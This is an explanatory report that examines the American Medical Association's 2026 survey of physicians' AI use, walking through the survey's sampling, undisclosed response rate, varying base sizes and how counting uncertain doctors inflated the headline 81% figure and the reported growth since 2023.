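# The AMA's 2026 survey of physicians' use of AI

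## The AMA, its survey and the AI tools doctors use

In March 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, published a survey of how doctors use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they think of it. The AMA surveyed 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2. In its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA (2026) reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. According to the tables in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the 81% includes 72% who picked at least one use of AI from a list and 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.

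### The association and its word for AI

Most American doctors do not belong to the AMA. In *Demographic Characteristics of the House of Delegates and AMA Leadership*, the AMA (2025) counted 290,796 members at the end of 2024, about 19% of the country's 1,553,690 physicians and medical students. The membership also skews young, with students and residents (doctors still in specialist training) making up some 47% of members but 19% of all physicians and medical students. Membership passed 300,000 in 2025, according to the AMA's *2025 Annual Report*. The association's claim to speak for doctors in general rests less on its membership than on its House of Delegates, which sets AMA policy and has seats for state and specialty medical societies. The AMA brings together more than 190 such societies.

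The AMA has its own stake in how medicine adopts AI. It publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US doctors use to bill for their work, and CPT now includes a taxonomy of AI services. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA launches initiative in bid for AI policy leadership* describes the AMA as an organization with significant power in Washington that helps decide which services and technologies get paid for. Much of its lobbying concerns who may do a doctor's job. In 2025, the AMA worked with state and specialty societies to block more than 95 bills that would have let physician assistants, pharmacists, optometrists and others do more of that work.

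The AMA writes "augmented intelligence" where nearly everyone else writes "artificial intelligence". It adopted its first policy on the subject in June 2018. In a May 2018 report, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*, the association accepted "artificial intelligence" as the name for computer methods that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. But it argued that health care needed a different name for what clinicians can decide with the help of such methods. The AMA's web page *Augmented intelligence in medicine* defines the phrase by AI's assistive role, meaning that AI should be designed to enhance human intelligence and not replace it.

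"Augmented intelligence" refers to the same technology as "artificial intelligence", but the term also expresses the AMA's position that the doctor stays in charge. The AMA put this more bluntly in a press release titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*. "Augmented" describes many current tools well enough, since they produce drafts that a doctor corrects and signs. It describes AI agents less well, because they can carry out several steps in a row without a person overseeing each one. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reported that the AMA now has four questions for any agent that takes on clinical tasks, including what the agent may do and who is responsible for it.

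The survey came from the AMA's Center for Digital Health and AI, which launched in October 2025. The AMA said at the launch that the Center would work with regulators and companies on benchmarks for safe and effective AI, fit the tools to the way clinics run, train doctors to use them, and build partnerships with technology firms, researchers and government. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, complained that technology companies promote AI as a way to see more patients, when doctors want more time with each one (MedCity News, 2025). The Center has since issued *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, a report on physicians' responsibility and accountability for care that involves AI.

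Fierce Healthcare judged the AMA late to this area and saw the Center partly as a way to keep regulation friendly to physicians. So the AMA both measures doctors' use of AI and campaigns over the terms of that use. This is a reason to read the survey's question wording and tables as well as the press release, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### What the tools do

"AI" in a clinic can mean a program that writes up a visit or one that looks for disease in a photograph of the eye. Most of these tools work inside or alongside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians keep patients' charts, orders and messages. Several use a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and summarize prose. Tools that produce text or other content, such as a chatbot's answer or a draft clinical note, are called generative AI.

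The AMA gave doctors a list of 17 tasks, which it calls use cases. The common kinds of AI tools match these tasks only roughly.

| Tool | What goes in and what comes out | Nearest use case on the AMA's list |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe (or ambient scribe) | Sound of the visit in, draft clinical note out | Documentation of billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes |
| Chart summary | The patient's existing record in, short overview out | Generation of chart summaries |
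| Drafted reply | A patient's message and parts of the chart in, suggested answer out | Draft responses to patient portal messages |
| Research or reference chatbot | A doctor's question in, written answer out | Summaries of medical research and standards of care |
| Diagnostic aid | An image, heart tracing or set of findings in, possible diagnosis out | Assistive diagnosis |
| Predictive model | Data from the record in, estimated risk out | Prediction of health risks, quality gaps, and treatment outcomes |
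| Billing tool | A finished note in, billing codes or an insurance request out | The same line as AI scribes, or automation of insurance pre-authorization |

The survey's list of AI uses cannot show exactly how many doctors use AI scribes. It groups visit notes with billing codes, so a doctor with a scribe would tick the same box as a doctor whose only AI tool proposes billing codes. Progress notes, which a scribe may also write, are listed separately with discharge instructions and care plans. The list also includes tasks that are not in the table, including translation, chatbots that deal with patients directly, and simulated patients for training.

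### One visit to the doctor

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure has an appointment with her family doctor. A clinic may not have all the tools described below, but each would fit naturally into her visit.

A predictive model may have scored the patient's risk before she arrives. It uses EHR data such as her age, blood sugar readings and past admissions to estimate the chance of an event like a hospital stay within the year. Staff can then telephone the patients with the highest scores. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, points out that much of what vendors sell as AI extends older statistical techniques such as logistic regression, and a risk score of this kind can be an example. The doctor may see only a flag beside a name, and could be unsure whether the clinic uses AI at all.

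Shortly before the appointment, the doctor opens the patient's chart, which holds years of notes, letters and test results. A chart-summary tool condenses them to a page or less. This saves reading time, but the summary may leave out an old drug reaction that matters today.

An AI scribe records the conversation in the exam room through a phone or microphone and converts the speech to text. A language model then arranges the text into a clinical note with the patient's complaint, the findings and the plan. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes the doctor's own note. Any mistake the doctor misses stays in the chart and can be repeated in later summaries.

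A doctor whose patient developed a cough after starting a new blood pressure tablet might ask a reference chatbot whether the drug could be the cause. In *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Patel, Liu and Jena (2025) contrast this kind of product with the peer-reviewed written summaries of clinical topics that clinicians have traditionally used. The newer platforms use large language models to write a conversational answer on the spot. The doctor could also ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

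Diabetes can damage the retina, so a nurse photographs the back of each eye and a diagnostic aid checks the pictures for signs of disease. Similar software works on X-rays, skin lesions, pathology slides and electrocardiograms. A mistake here is more serious than a clumsy sentence in a note because a missed finding can mean a missed treatment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* concludes that evidence, oversight and monitoring should match the clinical stakes rather than the marketing.

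Once the doctor has signed the note, a billing tool proposes codes for the clinic to send to the insurer. Another tool may fill in a request for pre-authorization, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment. Patients don't see either step. Until recently, US health AI focused on helping with clinical decisions, according to *Leveraging AI to reduce operational healthcare costs*, even though operational and administrative work cost as much as $950 billion in 2019 by one estimate.

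On Thursday she writes to ask whether she can take her tablets at night. Her message arrives through the patient portal, the part of the EHR that patients can log in to, and a drafting tool writes a reply based on the message and her chart. The doctor can edit and send the draft, or delete it and start again. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, participants hoped that AI could answer some questions after a visit and help to monitor patients between appointments, but they worried that tools such as ChatGPT overgeneralize and lack clinical accuracy. A doctor can correct a drafted reply before the patient sees it, but not an answer that a chatbot gives her directly.

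### Having a tool, trying it and using it every day

A hospital or clinic usually has to buy the scribe, the chart summaries and the drafted replies, because they need a connection to the EHR. A reference chatbot doesn't need that connection, so a doctor can open one on a phone between patients, and the hospital may never know. This affects privacy, because a hospital's contract can limit what the vendor does with patients' data, while a doctor who pastes a case into a public chatbot may have no such agreement.

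The AMA asked for separate privacy ratings for tools that an institution provides and tools that it does not, but its question about use did not separate them. Doctors marked the use cases they "currently incorporate" into their practice, so a doctor with a chatbot on a personal phone and a doctor whose hospital has spent a year installing one can give the same answer. The AMA notes that these answers are self-reported and do not verify what any organization has deployed.

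That answer also doesn't show how often anyone uses the tool. Suppose a hospital buys scribe licenses for all 100 of its doctors. Sixty try the scribe, and six months later 20 still use it every day. Access is 100%, use at least once is 60% and daily use is 20%, and a press office could truthfully put any of the three in a headline. The 20 daily users and some of the other 40 who tried the scribe would presumably say they "currently incorporate" it, depending on how each of them understood the words.

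The AMA asked how often doctors use AI in their private lives, with answers from "never" to "daily", but its results for medical practice have no equivalent scale. Other surveys do measure how often doctors use AI at work. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, counted those who use AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work. Doximity's percentages and the AMA's therefore measure different things, even where they are close.

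### Which evidence answers which question

Surveys are a good way to learn what doctors believe they do, and almost the only way to learn what they hope for and fear. The results depend on how well doctors remember, how the questions are worded and who replies.

Software logs can show how often doctors open a product and what they type into it. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* examines which practitioners use AI in the clinic and what they ask. But a log covers only one product or hospital system, so it misses a chatbot open in another window. Patel and colleagues used less direct evidence, internet searches and website traffic, which can measure interest in a tool but not whether it affected anyone's care.

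A survey of institutions, in which hospitals report the AI tools they have bought or switched on, is the better source on access. It doesn't show whether doctors use those tools.

Researchers use trials to test whether a tool does any good. They give the tool to some doctors and not to comparable others, ideally at random, and then compare the groups on an outcome such as hours spent on notes. AI scribes are well suited to such trials because the EHR already logs the time doctors spend writing. Diagnoses that doctors would have missed without AI are much harder to count.

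## How the 2026 survey was carried out

Doctors took part voluntarily over 19 days in January and February 2026. The AMA kept their answers confidential and published only totals. It told doctors to answer for their primary practice environment, so a surgeon who operates at a university hospital and spends one day a week at a private clinic should have answered only for the hospital.

The AMA also changed which responses it counts. In 2023 and 2024 it included only doctors who completed the survey. In 2026 it added "qualified partial responses", from doctors who answered enough questions for the AMA to use but not all of them. It doesn't define "enough". According to Fierce Healthcare, respondents had to answer every question in earlier waves but not in 2026. The number of doctors behind each percentage therefore varies a good deal within the 2026 report, and it is well below 1,692 for the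 question about using AI.

### Who answered

The AMA gives this profile of the respondents.

| Characteristic | Respondents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Region | South 35%, Midwest 22%, Northeast 22%, West 21% |
| Specialty | Primary care 25%, hospital-based specialties 20%, medical specialties 15%, surgical specialties 13%, pediatrics 10%, psychiatry and behavioral health 8%, obstetrics and gynecology 6%, other or not specified 3% |
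| Practice setting | Group practice 38%, hospital 24%, solo practice 11%, medical school 9%, other or not specified 17% |
| Ownership | 23% own all or part of their practice |
| Years in practice, not counting residency or fellowship | Median 20 |
| Direct patient care | Median 35 hours a week |
| Physicians in the practice | Median 26 |

Another AMA survey, the *Physician Practice Benchmark Survey*, is the best yardstick for how typical these doctors' working arrangements are. Every two years since 2012, it has tracked how doctors organize their practices and get paid. According to Garvey (2025), in *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before*, the 2024 round surveyed 5,000 physicians who had finished residency, cared for patients at least 20 hours a week and did not work for the federal government.

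In the AI survey, 23% of respondents had an ownership stake in their practice. AuntMinnie's *Physicians slide away from practice ownership* reports that the share in the Benchmark Survey was 35.4% in 2024. Some of the gap could come from residents and federal doctors, few of whom would own a practice, but the AMA doesn't say whether they were eligible for the AI survey. They would have to make up about a third of the sample to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely because the median respondent has 20 years in practice.

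The respondents also seem to work in larger practices than most doctors. Half were in practices with 26 or more physicians. Garvey reports that 47.4% of physicians in the Benchmark Survey worked in practices with ten or fewer, though the AMA may have treated hospital employees differently in the two surveys.

The shares of doctors in solo practice are close, at 11% in the AI survey and 11.9% in the 2024 figures in Becker's ASC Review's *How physician practice types have changed since 2012*. The other settings are hard to compare. Single-specialty and multispecialty groups together account for 65% of doctors in the Benchmark Survey, but only 38% of the AI survey's respondents chose "group practice". Differences between the surveys' categories probably explain much of this gap. A doctor in a hospital-owned group counts as a group doctor in the Benchmark Survey but could reasonably have chosen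 "hospital" in the AI survey.

The shortage of owners in the sample may have only a small effect on the figure for AI use. If, hypothetically, 62% of owners and 75% of other doctors use AI, a sample with 23% owners would give an overall share of 72%, which is what the AMA found. Raising owners to their national share of 35.4% would lower that figure to about 70%, so even a 13-point difference between the two groups would change the total by less than two points.

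The sample's share of primary care doctors looks close to the profession's, but its share of pediatricians looks high. *6 stats on the physician workforce*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, gives counts from a 2022 report by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Internal medicine and family medicine together made up about 25% of some 950,000 active physicians, the same as the "primary care" share in the AI survey. Pediatricians made up about 6% of the profession but 10% of respondents. The AMA may have counted children's heart specialists and similar doctors under pediatrics, which would explain some of the excess.

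The share of the AI survey's respondents in each region is within three points of the national share of licensed doctors, although the national figures at hand date from 2010. Becker's Spine Review's *Distribution of US Physicians With Active Licenses by Region* reports that year's counts by smaller areas of the country. They add up to about 23% in the Northeast, 22% in the Midwest and 23% in the West, which leaves about 32% for the South.

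A doctor with twenty years in practice would typically be around 50. *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (Young, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistent average age of 51.8 among nearly 1.1 million licensed physicians. The AMA also asked about age and gender but left both out of the published profile. Women make up 39.2% of active physicians, according to the AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), but nobody outside the AMA can tell whether the share of women in the survey was close to that.

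The respondents appear to be working clinicians, but their median of 35 hours of direct patient care is harder to judge because the national figures differ. The AMA's *Results from the 2024 Physician Practice Information Survey* puts the average at 1,936 hours a year, or about 40 a week for a doctor who works 48 weeks. The AMA's *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* gives an average of 27.2 hours for 2024, within a working week of 57.8 hours. That lower figure comes from organizations that chose to survey their doctors with the AMA, and it leaves out 13 hours of indirect care such as entering orders.

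The sample resembles the profession on several traits but leans toward employed doctors in larger practices. These traits don't include interest in AI, which is the trait most likely to affect both whether a doctor answers a survey on AI and what the doctor says in it.

### What the AMA has not published

The 2026 report leaves out the facts a reader would need to judge how doctors came to be in the sample:

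- the response rate, which is the share of invited doctors who answered;
- the sampling frame, which is the list from which the AMA drew the doctors it invited;
- the method of recruitment, including whether the AMA paid people to take part;
- any weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the profession;
- the margin of error.

The response rate is probably the most serious omission. The AMA could have obtained 1,692 responses by inviting 4,000 doctors, a rate of 42%, or 80,000, a rate of 2%. A low rate leaves more room for the people who answered to differ from those who didn't, though it doesn't prove that the results are wrong. Survey researchers call the resulting error non-response bias. Doctors who use a chatbot every day might be more willing to answer questions about AI than doctors with no interest in it, which would push up the figure for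 use. But some strong opponents of AI would also be eager to answer, and some heavy users would be too busy, so the direction of the bias isn't certain.

The AMA says somewhat more about how it carried out the previous wave, in 2024. In its report on that survey, the AMA (2025) says it ran the questionnaire on Qualtrics, an online survey platform, and drew its sample of practicing physicians from the AMA Physician Professional Data file. This file covers every doctor of medicine in the United States and most doctors of osteopathic medicine, who hold the other US medical degree, according to a July 2025 AMA fact sheet (AMA, 2025). The sample can therefore include the many physicians who don't belong to the AMA.

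That list is a good starting point, but the AMA gives no response rate or weighting for 2024 either. Owners were also scarce in the 2024 sample, at 307 of 1,183 respondents (26%). The AMA may have used the same platform and file in 2026, but it doesn't say so in the new report, and the similarity between the two samples is too weak to show that it did.

The AMA has published much more about some of its other surveys. Medical Economics (2025) reported that the Benchmark Survey ran in August and September 2024 and had a response rate of 43%. The AMA also hired the research firm Mathematica to survey medical practices about their costs and doctors' hours. Grau, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) describe that work in more than 50 pages in *2023-2024 Physician Practice Information Survey Methodology Report*. They built a list of practices from a Medicare file and a second database called OneKey, divided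 the list into groups and drew a random sample from each. They then calculated response rates and weighted the answers, first to allow for practices that didn't respond and then to match known numbers of physicians by specialty and practice size. They also disclose adding responses from outside the random sample, obtained through Medscape and the AMA.

The practice-cost survey was meant to inform Medicare's payment rates, so it needed a stricter method than a survey of opinions about AI. The AI survey doesn't need 50 pages on its method, but its report could give the response rate and a sentence on how physicians were recruited.

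The AMA's report gives the number of participants as 1,692, but TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* states that the AMA polled 2,051 physicians. TechTarget doesn't explain the difference, and the AMA's report doesn't mention the higher number. The AMA's own news story, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), agrees with the report, stating that nearly 1,700 doctors responded.

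### How many doctors answered each question

The AMA calculates each percentage from the doctors who answered that question. The number who answered, called the base size (n), varies widely between questions.

| What the AMA asked about | n |
|---|---|
| Whether AI gives an advantage in caring for patients | 1,692 |
| Whether more use of AI is exciting or concerning | 1,689 |
| Use of AI outside work | 1,685 |
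| Expected effects of AI, such as on efficiency and privacy | 1,603 |
| What would help doctors adopt AI tools | 1,490 |
| Regulatory priorities; training received | 1,419 |
| AI use cases the doctor currently incorporates into practice | 1,342 |
| Effects on burnout; preferred form of training; help in assessing tools | 1,262 |
| Patients' use of AI | 1,180 |
| Loss of skills | 1,163 |
| When the doctor expects to start using a given tool | 1,040 |
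| Type of evidence the doctor looks for | 422 |

Two of the smallest respondent counts, 1,040 and 422, have less to do with doctors quitting the survey partway. The AMA asked about future use only when a doctor had rated a use case as at least moderately relevant to their practice, which explains some of the fall to 1,040. The 422 who answered the question about types of evidence may also be a selected group. When the AMA asked 1,262 doctors what would help them assess or implement AI tools, 33% chose clinical evidence, and 422 is 33% of 1,262. The AMA may therefore have put the question about types of evidence only to the doctors who chose that answer, though it doesn't confirm this. If so, the finding that half of the 422 look for peer-reviewed literature describes doctors who already care about clinical evidence and is weak evidence about the rest.

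The survey grew from 1,183 respondents in 2024 to 1,692 in 2026, but the change in the rule for counting respondents may account for all of that growth. Only 1,163 doctors answered the 2026 question about loss of skills. If the AMA put that question to everyone, no more than 1,163 people can have answered every question, and the 2026 sample would have been smaller than the 2024 one under the old rule.

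Including partial responses is reasonable. Throwing away a doctor's first 20 answers because the doctor skipped the 21st wastes information, and it may tilt the sample toward people who are very patient or strongly interested in AI. However, including partial responses makes the headline sample size larger than the number of physicians behind the main result. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, for instance, reports the 81% and a survey of 1,692 physicians without mentioning that the 81% comes from 1,342 of them.

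### What the missing answers could do to the result

Of the 1,692 doctors who responded to the survey, 350, or about one in five, did not answer the AMA's question about current use of AI. Of the 1,342 who did, 72% (about 966) named at least one use. The share of all respondents who use AI could therefore be anywhere from about 57%, if none of the other 350 use it, to about 78%, if all of them do.

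| Assumption about the 350 | Users among them | Share of all 1,692 |
|---|---|---|
| All use AI | 350 | 78% |
| They use AI at the same rate as the others | 252 | 72% |
| They use AI at half that rate | 126 | 65% |
| None use AI | 0 | 57% |

The same calculation for the AMA's 81%, which includes doctors who were unsure what their practice offers, gives a range from 64% to 85%. The ends of these ranges are very unlikely because they would require all 350 doctors to be alike. But a rate somewhat below 72% among those doctors is plausible and would lower the total by a few points.

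Much depends on why these doctors didn't answer. Those who ran out of time and closed the survey before reaching the question may be much like everyone else. Those who skipped the long list of AI tools because none applied to them would mostly be non-users, although the list did include "none of the above". The AMA prints the wording of many questions but not the full questionnaire in order, so an outsider can't tell how many doctors stopped early and how many skipped the question.

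A margin of error would not have settled this. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.72 and n = 1,342, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 70% to 74%. If researchers drew many random samples of this size and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

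The margin-of-error formula assumes that chance alone decided which doctors ended up in the sample, so it does not account for doctors who choose not to answer. With four times as many respondents, the margin would shrink to 1.2 points, but if AI enthusiasts were still twice as likely to respond, the resulting bias would be just as large.

This applies even more to the doctors who never responded, whom the range from 57% to 78% leaves out. Suppose one in ten invited doctors responded, and 72% of respondents use AI but only 50% of the others do. The share among everyone invited would then be about 52%, far outside the 2.4-point margin of error. No evidence suggests that the gap is this large, but without a response rate nobody can rule it out from the published figures.

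Chance affects results more in small groups of doctors, and the AMA reports several results by specialty or career stage without saying how many people are in each group. Surgical specialists are 13% of the sample, so about 150 of them answered the question about loss of skills if they responded at the same rate as everyone else. Of these specialists, 24% worry about losing their own skills, and the margin of error on that figure would be about seven percentage points even if the sample were perfectly random.

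The AMA already has data that could narrow the uncertainty about the 350 doctors who left the question about practice blank. All but seven of the 1,692 respondents reported how often they use AI outside work, so at least 343 of the 350 did. If these doctors use AI outside work about as often as the other respondents, a figure near 57% would be much less plausible. If they use it far less, the 72% is probably too high.

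## What the 81% counts and how much use has grown

The AMA's figures for physicians' use of AI all come from one question: "Which, if any, of these AI use cases ... do you currently incorporate into ..." Doctors could tick as many of the 17 use cases as applied, choose "none of the above", or answer that they were uncertain which AI use cases their practice has available.

Of the 1,342 doctors who answered, 72% (about 966) ticked at least one use case, 9% (about 121) said they were uncertain, and 19% (about 255) chose none of the above. The shares add up to 100%, so the AMA evidently put each doctor in only one group.

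The phrase "your practice" can mean either the way a doctor works or the clinic where the doctor works. The list has included customer-service chatbots since 2023, and a doctor whose clinic has one on its website might tick that box without ever using the chatbot. Conversely, a doctor who refuses to use her hospital's AI scribe would presumably choose "none of the above", but the AMA labels that group "No use cases present in practice", which would be wrong in her case.

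### How 72% became 81%

The 81% is the sum of the 72% who named a use and the 9% who were uncertain. Beside the chart of this split, the AMA describes the total as physicians "reporting any awareness or use of AI", but in the same report's executive summary it states that over 80% of respondents "currently use AI in a professional context". In its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA states that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices". O'Reilly, writing for the AMA's news service, calls the same number the "use rate".

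This wording conflicts with the methodology at the back of the AMA's report, which defines explicit AI use as selecting one or more named use cases. The AMA reports uncertain answers separately, as a measure of "awareness and visibility". By its definition, 72% of the doctors who answered use AI. TechTarget gave 72% as the share of physicians using AI, while EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) described the 81% as doctors whose organizations use it.

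The AMA's "awareness or use" figure includes the 9% of doctors who didn't know which AI tools their practice offers, even though they seem to be the least aware group in the survey. It excludes doctors who know for certain that their practice has no AI, although they are better informed.

The AMA had presented the 2024 results in the same way. It wrote in its press release *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI* that 66% of physicians "currently use AI in their practice". Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, called this a 78% jump from 38% in 2023, though 66 is 74% more than 38. In the slides *Opportunities & Tensions*, Margaret Lozovatsky (2025), the AMA's vice president of digital health innovations, described the 66% as respondents who said they use AI for at least one of the 15 use cases then on the list.

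The AMA's 2026 chart contradicts that description. It shows that 48% of the doctors in the 2024 wave named a use case and 18% were uncertain, so more than a quarter of those counted as users had not named any use of AI. That proportion fell to one in nine in 2026.

Counting uncertain doctors as users can also distort comparisons between groups of doctors. Robeznieks (2025), in *Ready for health AI?*, reports that 72% of employed physicians and 64% of those in private practice used AI in 2024. Both figures far exceed the 48% who named a use case in that wave, so they must include uncertain doctors. Employed doctors might well be more likely to be unsure what their software contains, because their hospital chooses it, and that alone could create a gap between the two groups.

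But some of the eight-point gap probably reflects a real difference in use. Robeznieks gives both groups' shares for seven tasks, and employed doctors used AI for an average of 1.08 of those tasks, against 0.94 for doctors in private practice. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from use without knowing the share of uncertain doctors in each group.

### Whether the uncertain doctors use AI

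The best argument for including the 9% is that doctors may use AI without noticing, because EHR companies now build it into software that clinics already have. The first point in Medical Economics' *10 things every physician should know about AI in medical practice* (2026) is that physicians are probably using AI already, whether they know it or not. The article lists Epic, Oracle Health and athenahealth among the companies that have built in AI features such as predictive tools and automatic flags for prior authorization.

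Many people in the general public use AI without realizing it. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) describes a Gallup-Telescope survey which estimated that 99% of Americans had used at least one product with AI in it, such as a navigation app, during the past week. Nearly two-thirds hadn't realized it.

Many doctors are also unsure whether they use AI. In the 2024 wave, the AMA asked them how certain they were that they used it in their practice, with separate questions for clinical and administrative tools. Lozovatsky reports their answers.

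| Answer in 2024 | Clinical AI tools | Administrative AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that they use them | 32% | 25% |
| Believe that they do, but not entirely sure | 13% | 14% |
| Unsure | 14% | 21% |
| Believe that they don't, but not entirely sure | 15% | 19% |
| Certain that they don't | 26% | 21% |

For clinical tools, 42% of doctors weren't certain whether they used AI, and for administrative tools 54% weren't. This is good evidence that a question about use will miss some AI, but not that every uncertain doctor is a user. Slightly more doctors thought, without being sure, that they didn't use clinical AI than thought they did (15% against 13%), and the difference was larger for administrative AI (19% against 14%).

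The uncertain doctors in 2026 had also just read a list of 17 tasks and could have ticked any that they recognized. If they use AI, it probably works in the background, such as a risk score in the EHR. The most common tasks on the list are harder to overlook, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to summarize research knows that she has done so, even if she doesn't know how the software works.

A practice can also own an AI tool that its doctors don't use. Medical Economics points out that many practices have AI features they have never activated. Even an active tool may have few users. In *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 658 emergency physicians, 52% had AI from their institution integrated into their practice, but only 18% regularly used AI to document visits and 22% used it to support clinical decisions. The respondents were 2%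 of the American College of Emergency Physicians' members, so the exact percentages may not hold for the specialty.

Another problem with the argument from unnoticed use is that it also applies to doctors who chose "none of the above." A doctor can be sure she uses no AI while her EHR calculates a risk score for every patient she sees. If unnoticed use counts, some of the 19% who chose that answer in 2026 are users, as are some of the 62% who chose it in 2023. Counting unnoticed use consistently could bring the share of users close to 100%, as it did for the American public. It would also raise the 2023 figure and eliminate much of the growth that the AMA reports.

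The EHR company athenahealth had a similar result and handled it better. The Harris Poll surveyed 1,001 physicians for the company in January 2025, two months after the AMA's second wave. *AI moving from hype to habit in physician workflows* (Bassolino, 2025) reports that 33% said their organization used AI, 44% said it did not and 23% weren't sure. Bassolino suggests that many clinicians may be using AI without realizing it, which is also the AMA's best argument. But she reports the three groups separately and doesn't add the 23% to the 33% to claim that 56% of physicians use AI.

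If half of the uncertain doctors in the AMA's survey use AI without knowing it, the total for 2026 would be between 76% and 77%. It would be 74% if a quarter of them do, and 81% only if all of them do. The right figure from this survey for known use is 72%. The total including unnoticed use can't be determined from the survey, because the AMA didn't test what software the doctors had.

### The trend since 2023

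The AMA has asked physicians about their use of AI three times. The 38% figure first appeared in *Physicians enthusiastic but cautious about health care AI*, an AMA press release on the August 2023 survey. In that survey, physicians who didn't name a use case could only answer "none of the above." The AMA added an answer for physicians who were unsure in 2024.

| | August 2023 | November 2024 | January to February 2026 |
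|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one use case (explicit use) | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain which use cases the practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| None | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Figure the AMA publicized as use | 38% | 66% | 81% |
| Use cases on the list | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Doctors who answered (n) | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |
| Doctors who did not finish the survey | Left out | Left out | Included if they answered enough |

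The AMA says use has more than doubled, based on a rise from 38% to 81%. But the 38% covers only doctors who named a use, while the 81% includes those who were uncertain. The share who named a use is the closest thing to a consistent measure across the waves. It rose from 38% to 48% to 72%, which is an increase by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.1 using the AMA's figures.

This changes the growth rate only slightly. If all the samples were random, the margin of error would put the increase in explicit use at a factor of about 1.7 to 2.1. The rise of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about four points either way. "Nearly doubled" is a fair summary, and use has grown a great deal even without counting the uncertain doctors.

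The choice of measure has a much larger effect on when the growth appears to have happened. The publicized figures rose by 28 points between 2023 and 2024 and then by 15, which looks as if adoption was rapid but has begun to slow. Explicit use rose by 10 points and then by 24. The two intervals are about the same length (15 months and a little over 14), so by this measure adoption sped up considerably after November 2024.

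Most of the apparent surge in 2024 came from the new answer option. The share of doctors choosing "none of the above" fell by 28 points between the first two waves. Explicit use accounted for 10 of those points, and the new uncertain group accounted for the other 18. Each wave surveyed a new group of respondents, so the figures can't show how individual doctors changed. But doctors who were uncertain in 2023 had no obvious answer except "none of the above", unless they guessed at a use case.

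If 18% of doctors would also have chosen the uncertain answer in 2023, that year's awareness-or-use figure would have been 56% instead of 38%, and the rise to 81% would be a factor of about 1.4. The true share of uncertain doctors in 2023 might have been higher or lower than 18%, and the AMA cannot now recover it.

The AMA offered the uncertain answer in both the November 2024 and 2026 surveys, so the awareness-or-use figure is useful for measuring growth between them. The share of doctors who were uncertain fell from 18% to 9%. Some of them may have been using AI in 2024 and only learned by 2026 that it was AI, which would raise explicit use without any change in how they work. If every uncertain doctor in both surveys was a user, use grew by 15 points. If none of them were, it grew by 24 points. Either would be a large change in just over a year.

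The AMA did not survey doctors in 2025, although its press release describes the survey as annual since 2023. Fierce Healthcare more accurately calls the polling "near-annual". Because of the gap, the three surveys don't show whether adoption rose steadily through 2025 or jumped in the last few months before the 2026 survey.

### Other changes between the waves

The AMA says that changes to its questionnaire limit strict comparison across the waves. In 2026 it added two use cases to the list: clinical chatbots for patients and virtual patient simulations for training. A doctor who used AI only for one of these would count as a user in 2026 but not earlier. There are probably few such doctors, because most who use AI for either purpose would presumably use it for something else too. The longer list is therefore unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 24-point rise.

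Including incomplete responses could have raised or lowered the 2026 figure. If no more than 1,163 doctors finished the survey, as the count for the question about loss of skills suggests, at least 179 of the 1,342 who answered the question about use did not finish it. If these 179 were less interested in AI and only half used it, explicit use among the remaining doctors would be about 75%, and the growth since 2023 would be slightly larger than it looks. If heavy users of AI were too busy to finish, the growth would be slightly smaller. The AMA could settle this by publishing the 2026 result for complete responses alone, as it did for the earlier waves.

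The AMA warns that differences between years may partly reflect doctors' growing ability to recognize AI tools as the technology matures, an effect that is harder to adjust for. For example, a doctor who used translation software in both 2023 and 2026 might have thought of it as AI only in 2026.

The first wave gives some support to this idea. In 2023, the AMA asked doctors how familiar they were with each of the 15 use cases. The share who were very or somewhat familiar ranged from 23% for predicting demand and staffing needs to 50% for assistive diagnosis. Doctors who had barely heard of a kind of tool could easily have failed to notice that they had it.

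The 2023 list may have missed some deliberate use as well. In a separate question, 22% of doctors said they used ChatGPT, Bard or another commercial language model often or occasionally in their professional lives. Only 6% ticked research summaries, the listed use that seems closest to asking a chatbot a medical question. Some of the others may have used chatbots for letters, lectures or other work that wasn't on the list. The AMA doesn't say how many of the 22% chose "none of the above", but any who did used AI at work and weren't counted in the 38%.

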